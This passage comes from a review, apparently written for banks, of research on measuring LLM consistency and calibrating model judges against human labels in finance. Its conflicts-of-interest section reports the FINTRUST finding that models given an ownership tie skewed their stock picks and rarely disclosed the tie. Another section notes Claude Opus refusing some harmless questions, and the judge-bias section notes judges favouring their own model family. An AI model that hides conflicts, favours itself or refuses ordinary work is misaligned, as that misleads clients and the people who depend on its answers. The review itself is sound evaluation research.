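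The way the models were served is another possible cause. Qwen ran on a local machine and the other four ran on IBM's cloud service. The researchers describe their comparison of Qwen and Granite as validation across providers, but neither model ran in both places. They also cite work by Thinking Machines on batch size that suggests a different conclusion from their own. A 235-billion-parameter model in that work gave 80 different replies in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. This kind of variation comes from how the server does its calculations, so a bank that needs identical text from a large model may be able to get it by using a different server.

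Sixteen runs are also too few to support a claim of perfect consistency. The confidence interval for 16 matches out of 16 goes down to 80.6%. A model that departed from its usual reply one time in ten would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of giving 16 identical replies.

The comparison between models also counts replies as matching only when their text is identical, so it doesn't show how many of GPT-OSS-120B's varying replies would have given a client different information.

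### Later studies of financial agents

Khatchadourian is more cautious about comparing models in a later paper, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which examines recorded runs of AI agents that look up information and then make a decision. The agents handled invented alerts about suspicious transactions and invented errors in financial data. The small Qwen 2.5 7B made the same decision in all eight of its trials on 100% of the alerts and 94% of the data errors. Claude Opus 4, a much more capable model, made the same decision in every trial on 72% of the alerts and 64% of the data errors, even though it had only three trials per case and so fewer chances for its decisions to differ.

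Some of the perfect scores are only weak evidence in favour of small models. IBM's small Granite 3.3 also scored 100% on the alerts, but it never used any of the tools it had for investigating them. The software could inflate consistency too, because it filled in a default decision, such as "investigate", when it found no valid one in a reply. A model that got the format wrong every time would therefore have looked perfectly consistent. Khatchadourian notes that the model family, prompts, software and provider settings varied together, so their effects can't be separated.

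*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) then ran new trials in which two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each handled 100 cases three times. On average, about 95% of Terra's decisions and 94% of Sonnet's matched the model's most common decision for the case. The steps behind the decisions varied much more. When the comparison included the tools used, their order and the exact inputs, agreement fell to 51.5% for Terra and 45.0% for Sonnet.

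In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order on all three runs and escalated the problem to a person each time. But it worded one search differently on the first run and found no history, while on the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases, all escalated. An auditor would therefore find different evidence for the decision depending on the run, although a customer would notice no difference.

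A separate study, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), also points to the server as a source of variation. At temperature zero, OpenAI's small, cheap model gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time, while the open model Llama 3.1 8B did so less than a tenth of the time.

### Reliability and accuracy across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, asked whether models have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One test was GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The other was τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks and dropped the rest because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

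Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five rewordings of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. In other runs, they made some of the assistant's tools fail or changed the format of the data it received.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but reliability rose much less. The overall reliability score averages consistency across runs, robustness to changes, and how well a model's stated confidence matched its results. The score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks have more structure, which makes consistent behaviour easier. A bank's routine requests probably resemble the airline tasks more than open-ended web research.

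Most models handled technical faults well, but rewording the request hurt some of them badly, mainly on GAIA. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, where a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can send the assistant to the wrong web pages, and every later step builds on that mistake.

But the faults were much milder than they sound. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. In the outline of their code, the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a chance of success of 30%, then 50%, then 70%. By that outline, the assistant has to deal with a fault in only about 2% of calls, whereas the rewording affected every task, so the result doesn't show that a bank can worry less about outages than about phrasing.

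Some rewordings also changed the task. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, which leaves the assistant less to work out. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only filtering they describe removed stray formatting and very short texts.

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time, and a model that is highly accurate on the original wording can become much less accurate when the wording changes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and will probably remain so because researchers keep designing harder tests.

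This is a good reply for hard tasks, but most questions people ask a bank are not hard. The objection is more plausible on simple questions that the best models nearly always get right.

### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind, built at Google. One of the test's 544 questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

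The researchers wrote new questions and kept those that any of five recent models got wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then answered each question with only a pen and paper or a plain notepad, and the question stayed if at least three got it right. After further checks for ambiguity and errors, 136 original questions remained, and each has three variants in the final test.

To make a variant, the researchers renamed things, reordered clauses or changed the layout of a picture, while trying to test the same skill at the same difficulty. The correct answer could change, so this is not a paraphrase test. For example, a variant of a question about a notice account might change the notice period from 35 days to 60, and the assistant's answer should change with it. Each variant had to make at least one of seven models fail at least once.

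Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and a model judge compared the answers with a reference. The researchers used the six answers to estimate each question's pass^4, the chance that four answers would all be correct. They then multiplied the estimates for an original question and its three variants to estimate the chance that all 16 answers would be correct.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. By the stricter standard they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Lower-ranked models fell much more. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91.2% to 63.0%, and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 68.7% to 18.6%.

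A large drop is partly arithmetic, because a single mistake in 16 answers counts as a failure. If a model were right 97.8% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has that single-try accuracy but scored 92.4%, so its mistakes are not random, and it gets a few questions wrong almost every time and the rest right almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

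Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one set of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Some variants were probably harder for models than the originals, even though the researchers tried to keep the difficulty equal. A low score can therefore reflect a specific weakness as well as erratic behaviour.

The scores are a poor estimate of how often a bank's assistant would fail. The researchers deliberately chose questions that models tend to get wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On questions with text alone, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% by the strict standard, compared with 64% to 89% on questions with pictures. The lower figures matter more for a bank that lets customers send photographs of documents.

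The human comparison is also limited. A single person got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' accuracy on the whole test. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer the variants or to repeat their answers, so nobody knows how people would score by the 16-answer standard.

How much a model reasons before it answers can greatly affect its score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% by the strict standard at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at its lowest, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both. If a bank tests an assistant at a high setting and then lowers the setting to save money, it can no longer rely on the test.

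These results partly support the objection about capability. Ranking the 18 models by single-try accuracy instead of the strict standard swaps only two neighbouring pairs. A bank choosing between a strong model and a weak one for simple questions could go by accuracy alone. But the bank could not learn from accuracy how often the chosen model fails when it has to be right every time, which affects how many cases need a human check.

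### Rewording with the meaning held fixed

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, researchers at the University of Maryland reworded questions from six benchmarks and tested 18 to 21 models on each benchmark. They define a question's accessibility as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile shows how these shares are spread across a benchmark, including how many questions the model gets right in every wording, in only some, or in none.

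GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, with instructions to change the sentence structure or adopt a style such as formal, casual or polite. The researchers discarded any version that shared more than 80% of its words with the original. They kept a remaining version only if two other models judged that it had the same meaning as the original and an entailment classifier found that the two implied each other. The researchers kept questions with at least five valid wordings, and most had seven or more.

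The five annotators mentioned earlier agreed with this automatic check on about 97% to 98% of pairs. They divided the pairs among themselves, so this figure does not measure how often two people would agree about the same pair.

Even a few bad rewordings matter when a model has to answer every wording of a question correctly. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 2.3% of pairs. If all of those were bad rewordings and they were spread at random, about 15% of questions with seven wordings would have at least one. The typical model got about 20% of GSM8K questions right in some wordings and wrong in others, so bad rewordings could explain much of that variation. They could not explain most of it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, where the typical model's result depended on the wording for 55% of questions.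 A similar calculation gives at most about 17% of TruthfulQA questions with a bad rewording.

The researchers also checked whether random variation between runs could explain their results. They gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. A bank that only repeats its test questions word for word will therefore overestimate how reliable the assistant is for customers, who each word their questions differently.

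Accuracy was a poor guide to reliability when two models had similar scores. Among 164 pairs of models within three points of each other in accuracy, there were 40 (24%) in which the more accurate model had fewer questions that it answered correctly in every wording. The difference was statistically clear in 16 of those 40. This is the best evidence here that reliability should be measured separately, because a bank's shortlist will often consist of models with similar accuracy.

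Testing two wordings of each question takes no more model calls than a normal run if only half the questions are used. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, the researchers could still estimate the main results this way to within five points for every model. The estimates were worse on smaller benchmarks, so a bank with only 100 test questions should not test just half of them.

Ordinary rewordings show how an assistant handles typical customers, but some customers will phrase their requests in unusually difficult ways. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write rewordings that make other models fail. They counted a failure only if the tested model had answered the original question correctly and a model judge found the meaning unchanged. With one rewording per question, Qwen2.5-3B failed on 48% of TruthfulQA questions, and with five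 it failed at least once on 87%. GPT-5 failed on 6.2% with one rewording and 14.6% with five.

Training against a judge risks rewarding the rewording model for changes of meaning that the judge misses. GPT-5's low failure rate suggests that this explains few of the other models' failures, since GPT-5 would probably also have failed on questions whose meaning had changed.

### Whether smaller models are more consistent

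The studies seem to contradict each other about size, but they used different definitions of consistency.

| Study | What the model had to do | How smaller models did |
|---|---|---|
| Khatchadourian and Franco | Produce identical text | The two smallest of five did best overall |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Get the same outcome each time, right or wrong | Often as consistent as larger models, or more so |
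| Kelly and colleagues | Be right every time, across repeats and variants | The smallest, cheapest models did worst |
| *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* | Be right in every wording | Worse on average than larger models of the same family |

Small models do well on consistency measures that count repeated failure as consistent. On the outcome consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten scores 0.64, while one that succeeds eight times in ten scores only 0.36. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as tasks got harder, which the researchers see as a possible sign of reliable failure. They also suggest that larger models may vary more between runs because they may know several ways to solve a task, and both explanations could be true.

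Larger models usually do better when the model has to be right every time. The Maryland researchers have the cleanest evidence because they compared neighbouring sizes within the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 families, which removes many of the differences between companies. On average, one step up in size raised the share of questions that a model got right in every wording from 68% to 81% on GSM8K and from 51% to 61% on a benchmark of tool use.

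In some cases, though, a smaller model matched or beat a larger one. By Kelly and colleagues' strict standard, Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon scored higher than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 also beat the larger Claude Opus 5.5, largely because Opus refused to answer some harmless questions. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B failed on their TruthfulQA rewordings as often as Qwen2.5-3B, at 48%.

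So the evidence is far from enough to support the advice to use small models for regulated work. A bank that must send identical wording can use a fixed template for that part of the message, or a server that always does its calculations in the same order. For everything else, the bank needs the right answer each time, and a larger model is the better one to try first. The bank still has to run the test on its own questions, since two models of the same size can differ greatly.

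### Stable answers that are still wrong

These experiments measure stability only under the changes that the researchers chose. Khatchadourian and Franco fixed the order of retrieved passages, so they could not detect whether two customers would get different answers because the search ranked two clauses differently. The Maryland researchers used English rewordings written by a model, and real customers may phrase things in ways that a model would not generate. A bank can narrow this gap by taking rewordings from its own call transcripts and chat logs.

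Testing a wider range of changes would still not show whether a stable answer is acceptable. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs and found that agreement between the records was still perfect when the first call was missing from every one. Similarly, an assistant that never checks for evidence of hardship before releasing a customer's savings would score perfectly for consistency. Khatchadourian also found that agents sometimes repeatedly gave the same verdict on whether a banking action was allowed, even though that verdict broke the rules written for the test.

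When a question has a reference answer, a tester can catch such errors by scoring both correctness and consistency, as Kelly and colleagues did. Many banking questions depend on judgement and have no reference answer, and people are not very consistent on them. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with human survey data. People gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 73% of the time, and they agreed across rewordings of questions about values about 85% of the time. Eight of the nine models agreed across the rewordings every time. If experienced staff would disagree about whether a customer's illness counts as hardship, getting the same verdict from an assistant 100 times does not show that most of them would accept it.

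## Studies that compare models with human judgement

The direct way to find out whether people would accept a model's answers is to have them mark the answers. Testers often use a model judge for most of the marking and check its marks against a smaller number of human marks.

### What experts approve and what customers do

*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two pilots at the FCA that show how much the results depend on who does the marking. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of 241 financial and economic terms, each with an example. Both versions date from late 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but the problems with the marking would be the same today.

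The researchers gave the models standing instructions to act as a financial literacy teacher, write for a British eight-year-old and give no financial advice. They then tried three requests: one that only asked the models to explain the terms, one that asked them to simplify and define the terms, and one that added 20 sample definitions to the second request. For each combination of model and request, two FCA staff members scored the results from 1 to 5 on accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon, and how well the example fitted.

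Averaged over the four criteria, more than 90% of each model's marks were 4 or 5, but some individual results were weaker. With the bare request, only 72.9% of GPT-3.5's marks for absence of jargon were 4 or 5. With the request to simplify, 82.2% of GPT-4's marks for accuracy were 4 or 5, compared with 96.3% for the older GPT-3.5. A strict pair of markers could produce such a gap. Once the researchers allowed for differences between markers, neither the model nor the request had a clear effect on the marks.

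Ahmed and colleagues report no kappa or similar figure for agreement between the two markers. Several markers said the task was quite subjective and they found it hard to score consistently, so it is hard to know whether one marker's 4 meant the same as another's.

The researchers also tested whether automatic measures could replace the markers. A readability formula put the reference definitions at the level of 14- to 16-year-olds and GPT-4's best definitions at the level of 9- to 10-year-olds. A second measure compared the meaning of each definition with that of its reference. Neither measure was clearly related to the total human score. Definitions closer to the reference got slightly better marks for accuracy, but the markers could see the references while marking.

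The researchers looked at 49 definitions on which the markers and the automatic measures strongly disagreed. In 21 of them, the staff gave high marks to a definition that was harder to read than the reference, probably because they cared more about precision. Simple language could also mislead, as when one definition explained compound interest with "money fruit", although savings don't grow the way replanted crops do. A readability formula can't detect that problem, and an expert is poorly placed to judge what the public finds easy to read.

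The second pilot therefore tested guidance with 9,305 UK adults. Each played a saver who could put away £200 a month, would not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate without investing. They chose between an easy access account, a fixed-term account, a regular saver account and a cash ISA (a tax-free savings account). The regular saver was the right choice. The researchers randomly gave each person a page of questions and answers written by humans, the same page with a chatbot added, or only the chatbot. In the simulated chatbot, people could click on three prepared questions and read answers that a model had written in advance.

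Of the people who saw only the page, 49% chose the right account. Adding the chatbot made no real difference, while replacing the page with the chatbot lowered the figure by 12 percentage points. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because only 40% of those who opened it and clicked on at least one question chose correctly.

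The difference in understanding was much smaller. The page-only group answered 85% of the questions about savings accounts correctly, and the chatbot-only group scored about 2 percentage points lower. On a question about the penalties for withdrawing early from a fixed-term account, 94% of the page-only group were right, and the chatbot-only group did just as well. People can evidently understand a rule about withdrawals and still pick an unsuitable account, so a bank should test both whether customers understand an answer and what they do with it.

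People who had seen the chatbot were also more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, so a bank that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the harm.

The experiment is not strong evidence against chatbots in general. The wording and the layout changed together, so the researchers can't tell which caused the worse choices. A current assistant would also let customers ask their own questions, which might help them or lead to new mistakes.

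### Bankers and chatbots on the same clients

The savings task had one right answer. Often there is none, as when a banker decides how much investment risk suits a client, so bankers' judgement has to serve as the standard. The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) summarises a study of this kind by Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie. Bankers from one Swiss bank rated ten client descriptions on a risk scale from 1 to 5. Two chatbots from 2023, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, rated each description 16 times.

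For about half of the clients, the chatbots' scores did not differ significantly from the bankers', and the remaining differences had little economic effect. The bankers' scores varied more than the chatbots'.

Repeated runs of one chatbot only show how consistent it is with itself, not whether it judges risk better than the bankers. Disagreement among the bankers also makes it easier for a chatbot to look right. If their scores for a client run from 2 to 5, a chatbot that gives every client a 3 will not stand out, but it would if every banker had given 4.

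The chatbots differed from the bankers more in their reasons than in their scores. According to the Zurich summary, the chatbots relied on general rules and often missed details specific to the client. A chatbot might give every retired client a low score, overlooking that one of them has a large pension and doesn't need to draw on her savings. Hens and Nordlie conclude that the chatbots could provide a second opinion but could not replace an adviser. A bank repeating the study with a current model should have its bankers assess the explanations as well as the scores.

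### Conflicts of interest

Some standards come from the law. An adviser with a fiduciary duty must put the client's interests first and disclose any conflict of interest. *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on this duty, as part of a larger benchmark for finance.

Each item paired a company whose share price later rose with one whose price fell. The model received recent prices and social media posts, and its system prompt gave it an ownership tie to one of the two companies. Most models picked the rising company less often when the tie was to the falling one, although the tie should have made no difference. Telling them to be transparent made this bias worse.

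The models also rarely disclosed the tie. DianJin-R1, a small model specialised in finance, did so in 14.1% of cases, and none of the others exceeded 7.2%.

These rates are a poor guide to what a customer would read. The models had to choose between two outcomes, and Hu and colleagues looked for the disclosure in the models' reasoning, which a bank might never show to a customer. The grader, GPT-4.1 mini, was also one of the eleven models under test. The low rates are still a good reason for a bank to check disclosure in its own system, using the judgement of compliance staff as the reference.

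### How to calibrate a model judge

Ahmed and colleagues suggest further research on model judges, but warn that the judge itself would need validating and that people would probably still have to review some answers. Calibrating a judge means adjusting it and checking it against human labels until the bank knows how far to trust it.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe calibration in detail in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. Their assistant answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays customers bonuses for inviting friends.

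The work starts with a rubric, a list of criteria precise enough for two people to apply the same way. "Does the reply give the notice period for this customer's account?" is much better than "Is the reply helpful?", which is too vague. Real mistakes are a good source of criteria. Professional assessors reviewed 674 of the assistant's answers, and the researchers turned the errors into 14 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the assistant had confused the inviter with the invited friend. They kept the ten checks that the assistant failed in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than human operators did. They used these checks to train the assistant, but a bank could build a judge's rubric the same way.

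People then label a sample of replies, and the bank sets part of the sample aside. Stoianov and colleagues used 660 labelled answers to improve the instructions of a judge that looks for unsupported statements and broken rules. Then they stopped changing the instructions and tested the judge on another 1,025 answers. They needed this second set to find out whether the judge would work on answers that had not shaped its instructions. Three reviewers read each answer, and up to two more joined when they disagreed.

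The bank should measure agreement separately for each criterion, because a judge can be good at one and bad at another. The judge that checked for unsupported statements caught 74% of the answers that at least one reviewer had marked as wrong, and 83% of its flags matched a reviewer's, but its kappa was only 0.38. A second judge checked whether the assistant had dealt with what the customer wanted. On 270 held-back answers, it caught 42% of the errors with its original instructions and 75% with instructions rewritten to address its recurring mistakes. Its kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.60.

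A low kappa doesn't show which rater is wrong, so someone has to read the cases where they disagree. Stoianov and colleagues went through all 291 disagreements between the first judge and the reviewers.

| What they found | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge had missed a real error | 103 |
| Faulty reviewing software had garbled currency symbols, and reviewers had marked the answer wrong | 70 |
| The judge had flagged an unsupported addition that reviewers considered harmless | 67 |
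| The judge had correctly spotted missing information that reviewers overlooked | 40 |
| Other | 11 |

Faults in the human labels caused 110 of the disagreements, or 38%. Correcting those labels raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.62. The higher figure probably overstates the judge's agreement with correct labels, because nobody rechecked the answers on which the judge and the reviewers agreed. Any bad answer that both had passed kept its wrong label, and correcting only the disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it.

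Agreement can also hide faults. In 69 answers that both the reviewers and the judge marked as wrong, the reviewers objected to a garbled currency symbol, while the judge found a genuine breach of the rules.

With sound labels, a bank can also work out which of the judge's verdicts a person should check. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe one method in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, a testing framework for banking. They distrusted model judges because these may share the misconceptions of the models they grade and are hard to explain to a regulator, so they used simpler measures, such as the similarity between an answer and its source documents. But their method of relating scores to human labels works for any numerical score, including a judge's.

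The method has two stages. First, the tester fits a curve that converts the raw score into the probability that a person would accept the reply. Then the tester uses a separate set of labelled replies to see how far these probabilities are off, a technique called conformal prediction. For each reply in this set,

error = 1 − probability that the curve gave to the person's actual verdict

The tester finds a value q such that about 90% of these errors are at most q. For a new reply, the tester keeps as a possible answer every verdict with a probability of at least 1 − q.

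Suppose q is 0.7, so a verdict is kept only if its probability is at least 0.3. If a reply has a 0.9 probability of acceptance, only "accept" is kept, and the bank can use it. If the probability is 0.6, "reject" has a probability of 0.4, so both verdicts are kept and a person has to decide.

As long as new replies resemble the labelled ones, the verdicts the method keeps will include the person's verdict at least 90% of the time. But this is an average over all replies, so a method that marked everything "accept" could meet the target when most replies are good. Percentage agreement has the same weakness. A bank should therefore also check how well the method does on replies that people reject.

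All of this has to be repeated when the judge's model or instructions change, when the assistant changes, or when the bank rewrites its terms. A change in the judge's model can be hard to notice because the name may stay the same.

### Whether the work improved or the judge changed

*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) describes the development of a system that writes presentations for corporate and investment bankers. In most rounds of development, Anthropic's Claude Opus gave each of 17 presentations a score out of 100 and listed the worst defects, and coding agents then fixed many of them. The average score rose from 63.3 in the first round to 76.8 in the fourth. The rise could have come from better presentations, random variation in the grading, or a closer match to what Opus scores highly, since Opus's assessments had also guided the changes.

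To measure the random variation, the researchers had Opus grade identical files twice. The average score changed by 2.0 points in one round and 1.1 in another, and a single presentation's score could easily change by about 8. They estimated the random variation in the average at roughly 3 points. After round four, successive averages never differed by more than that, so the later work had no visible effect on the score.

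Claude Sonnet's scores were far less stable. It gave the round-five presentations an average of 86.8, which was 11.8 points above Opus. Five days later, in a more controlled set-up, it gave the same files 73.8. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but the settings, the tools and the model version behind the name may all have differed. A developer who had switched from Opus to Sonnet in round five would have seen the biggest rise in scores of the project, without any change to the presentations.

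The researchers then had eight judges from six model families compare the first round with the seventh. All eight scored the later presentations higher, by between 5.6 and 13.9 points, and the gain was statistically clear for every judge except Claude Haiku. Most of these judges had not been used in development, so the system had probably learned more than what Opus scores highly.

The judges agreed much less about individual presentations. The typical rank correlation between two judges fell from 0.63 in the first round to 0.30 in the seventh, perhaps partly because the presentations had become more alike. The judges' average scores for the seventh round ranged from 75.5 (Sonnet) to 93.4 (Qwen3.8-27B). Three lenient judges would have sent 9 or 10 of the 17 presentations to a client unchanged, while three strict ones would have sent none. If a bank let one judge approve documents, its choice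 of judge would largely determine whether a document was approved.

Gibert and colleagues recommend keeping the judge and its settings fixed during a comparison. If the judge has to change, the old and new judges should both grade a shared set of documents. No banker marked the 17 presentations, so it's impossible to tell from the scores whether any was good enough for a client. The researchers advise checking a sample with human experts before trusting a score's absolute value.

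### A score with a pass mark

Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, proposes a rubric for work on bonds, share offerings and takeovers. A judge scores each output from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Do the claims match the source? |
| Evidence traceability | Can a reviewer find the passage behind each claim? |
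| Numerical consistency | Do the figures match the source and one another? |
| Workflow completeness | Does the output cover every required step? |
| Source discipline | Is the output free of additions that the source does not support? |
| Decision usefulness | Could a banker act on the output? |
| Reviewability and auditability | Can a person verify the output and see how the model produced it? |

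The overall score is a weighted average, with weights that depend on the task. When a model extracts the terms of a bond, for example, numerical consistency counts most. For high-stakes regulated work, Ahuja recommends an average of at least 4 and no dimension below 3. Company profiles written by Claude Opus 4.7 and judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.0 but would fail the second condition because they scored 2.67 for decision usefulness.

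Ahuja tested four models that were available in May 2026 on five tasks. Four model judges marked the 104 outputs. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored between 4.09 and 4.31 when averaged over the judges, while the open model Llama 3.3 70B scored 3.15. Every judge ranked Llama last, but their top-ranked models differed.

The dimensions are useful as a checklist, but the pass mark of 4 is harder to defend. As a judge, GPT-5.5 was on average about 0.7 points stricter than Sonnet, so an output that Sonnet scored at 4.3 would probably fail with GPT-5.5. Ahuja accepts that scores are only comparable within one judge, and no human raters took part in this test. The threshold therefore means little until bankers have marked enough outputs to show how a 4 from the chosen judge compares with their own marks.

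### Order, length and family

Gibert and colleagues cite earlier research which found that judges can favour an answer because of its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. Each of these biases can distort a bank's choice between two assistants.

If a judge favours whichever reply comes first, and a bank always puts the current assistant's reply before the new version's, the new version will look worse than it is. Stoianov and colleagues therefore gave the judge each pair of answers in both orders when they compared two versions of their assistant. If the verdict changes with the order, a bank can count the pair as a tie.

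Order can matter even when a judge marks documents one by one. In the investment-banking study, the scores of presentations graded in the same session seemed to drift up or down together. Gibert and colleagues recommend repeating the grading with documents assigned to sessions at random.

Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer may be better. If a customer asks about early withdrawal, one assistant might give the notice period and the charge in two sentences, while another also adds three paragraphs about interest rates. A judge may rate the second answer higher for thoroughness, even though the customer is more likely to miss the charge in it.

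Gibert and colleagues tested whether the judges favoured longer text by removing the slides and comparing only the text. Their system's presentations had a median of 4,996 words, against 3,575 for those that Opus wrote directly from a short prompt. When Opus and Sonnet were the judges, the system tended to do better where its text was longer by a wider margin, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.46. The correlation was close to zero for two other judges. This is weak evidence of bias because it comes from only 17 presentations, but any bank can run the same check on its own scores and add a rubric criterion that penalises irrelevant material.

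A judge model's preference for its own family matters when a bank compares assistants built on different companies' models. In Ahuja's test, GPT-5.5 ranked itself first, and Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku both ranked Sonnet first. Gemini, which had no model from its own family in the test, preferred Claude Opus. In the text-only comparison by Gibert and colleagues, Opus scored its own text 4.7 points higher than the system's on a 95-point scale. The other four judges' results ranged from 2.1 points in favour of Opus to 0.8 in favour of the system.

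Neither result proves favouritism, since a judge may prefer text from its own model family because that text is better. The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from a company whose models are not being compared. Favouritism is less of a concern when the differences are large. In the text-only comparison, all five judges preferred the system's text to text the same underlying model wrote from a short prompt, for all 17 presentations.

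### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Adding a second judge doesn't help if both judges make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges mark 100 replies about OakNorth's fixed-term account. Twenty of the replies wrongly tell the customer that she can withdraw her money at any time by giving up 90 days' interest. Both judges know banking mainly from general web pages, where such a rule is common, so they pass all 20. They also reject the same ten replies for rudeness and pass the rest. Because they agree on every reply and kappa doesn't correct for shared mistakes, their kappa is 1 even though both missed all 20 errors.

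Agreement between two judges from the same model family is especially weak evidence that either is right. Ahuja compared how the judges ranked the 20 combinations of model and task. The rank correlation between Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku was 0.94, so a bank that used only these two would have been almost certain of the ranking. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both put Llama last overall, but their rank correlation was 0.03, so at least one of them must judge the finer differences poorly.

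Judges from different model families give better support, but mainly for rankings. Stoianov and colleagues had four judges from three families compare two versions of their assistant, and all four preferred the same one. They differed widely on how often it went wrong. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of that version's answers and Kimi K3 only 1.5%. Human assessors who reviewed live conversations gave stronger evidence for the ranking than a fifth judge would have, finding unsupported claims in 0.6% of the preferred version's answers and 5.0% of the other's.

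A bank can look directly for blind spots that its judges share. It can give the judge the terms of the account so that the judge doesn't have to rely on general knowledge. It can also plant replies with known errors and count how many the judge catches, much as Gibert and colleagues propose planting defects to test their own system's checks. People should also read some of the replies that every judge has passed, because errors that all the judges miss can only be found there.

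### When the human reference is unreliable

Calibration depends on sound human labels, and critics can fairly object that the labels are often unsound. The garbled currency symbols are one example. Stoianov and colleagues found a more basic problem in human operators' replies, which firms often use as examples of correct answers.

Walker, a checking agent built for the study, split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and searched for support for each claim in the documents and customer records available to the assistant. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims.

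Most of the unsupported claims were probably true. Manual review suggested that operators were wrong in at most about 5% of the examples inspected. About half of the unsupported claims depended on customer records that were missing or incomplete. Others depended on rules that were not written anywhere the assistant could find them. One such claim was that a status would update within 96 hours, and an editor later added this rule to the documents. In a test of Walker on 100 examples, about a third of its warnings were false alarms, so the true share of unsupported claims is probably below a quarter.

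An operator's reply can therefore be right and still be a bad standard for the assistant. An operator who has a customer's insolvency papers on file can tell her that the bank will release her fixed-term savings, but an assistant that cannot see the file should not tell her the same thing. Reviewers and judges need to work from the same evidence, or the bank should at least record what each of them could see.

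People with the same evidence will still disagree, and a bank that averages their marks loses useful information about how much they disagree. Marks of 1 and 5 have the same average as two marks of 3, but such a wide gap is a sign that the rubric is unclear or the case is contentious. The FCA researchers averaged their two markers' scores before comparing them with the automatic measures, so they could not allow for one marker being stricter than the other.

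Stoianov and colleagues instead counted how many reviewers flagged each answer. In the sets they used to develop the judge, 26% to 30% of the flagged answers had only one flag. On the held-back answers, the judge's kappa was 0.38 when one flag was enough to count an answer as wrong, and 0.43 when it took three. They used the single-flag standard for unsupported statements because they would rather review some good answers than miss bad ones. They required flags from three of the five reviewers when judging whether the assistant had dealt with the customer's request. A bank could make a similar distinction between errors that cost a customer money and errors of tone.

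People's preferences between answers, even when measured accurately, may not show which model does the job better. Stoianov and colleagues calibrated another judge on 1,500 pairs of answers in which three people had picked the better answer. They then used it to compare a version of the assistant trained to imitate operators' style with the version they eventually deployed. The judge rated the imitating version higher in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. With real customers, the imitating version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the version they eventually deployed closed 84.4%.

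A conversation can close without the problem being solved, since some customers give up. But experts also found critical errors in 2.8% of the imitator's conversations, compared with 0.9% for the other version. Before a bank uses a judge's score to choose between two assistants, it should test whether the higher-scoring one serves a small group of customers better.

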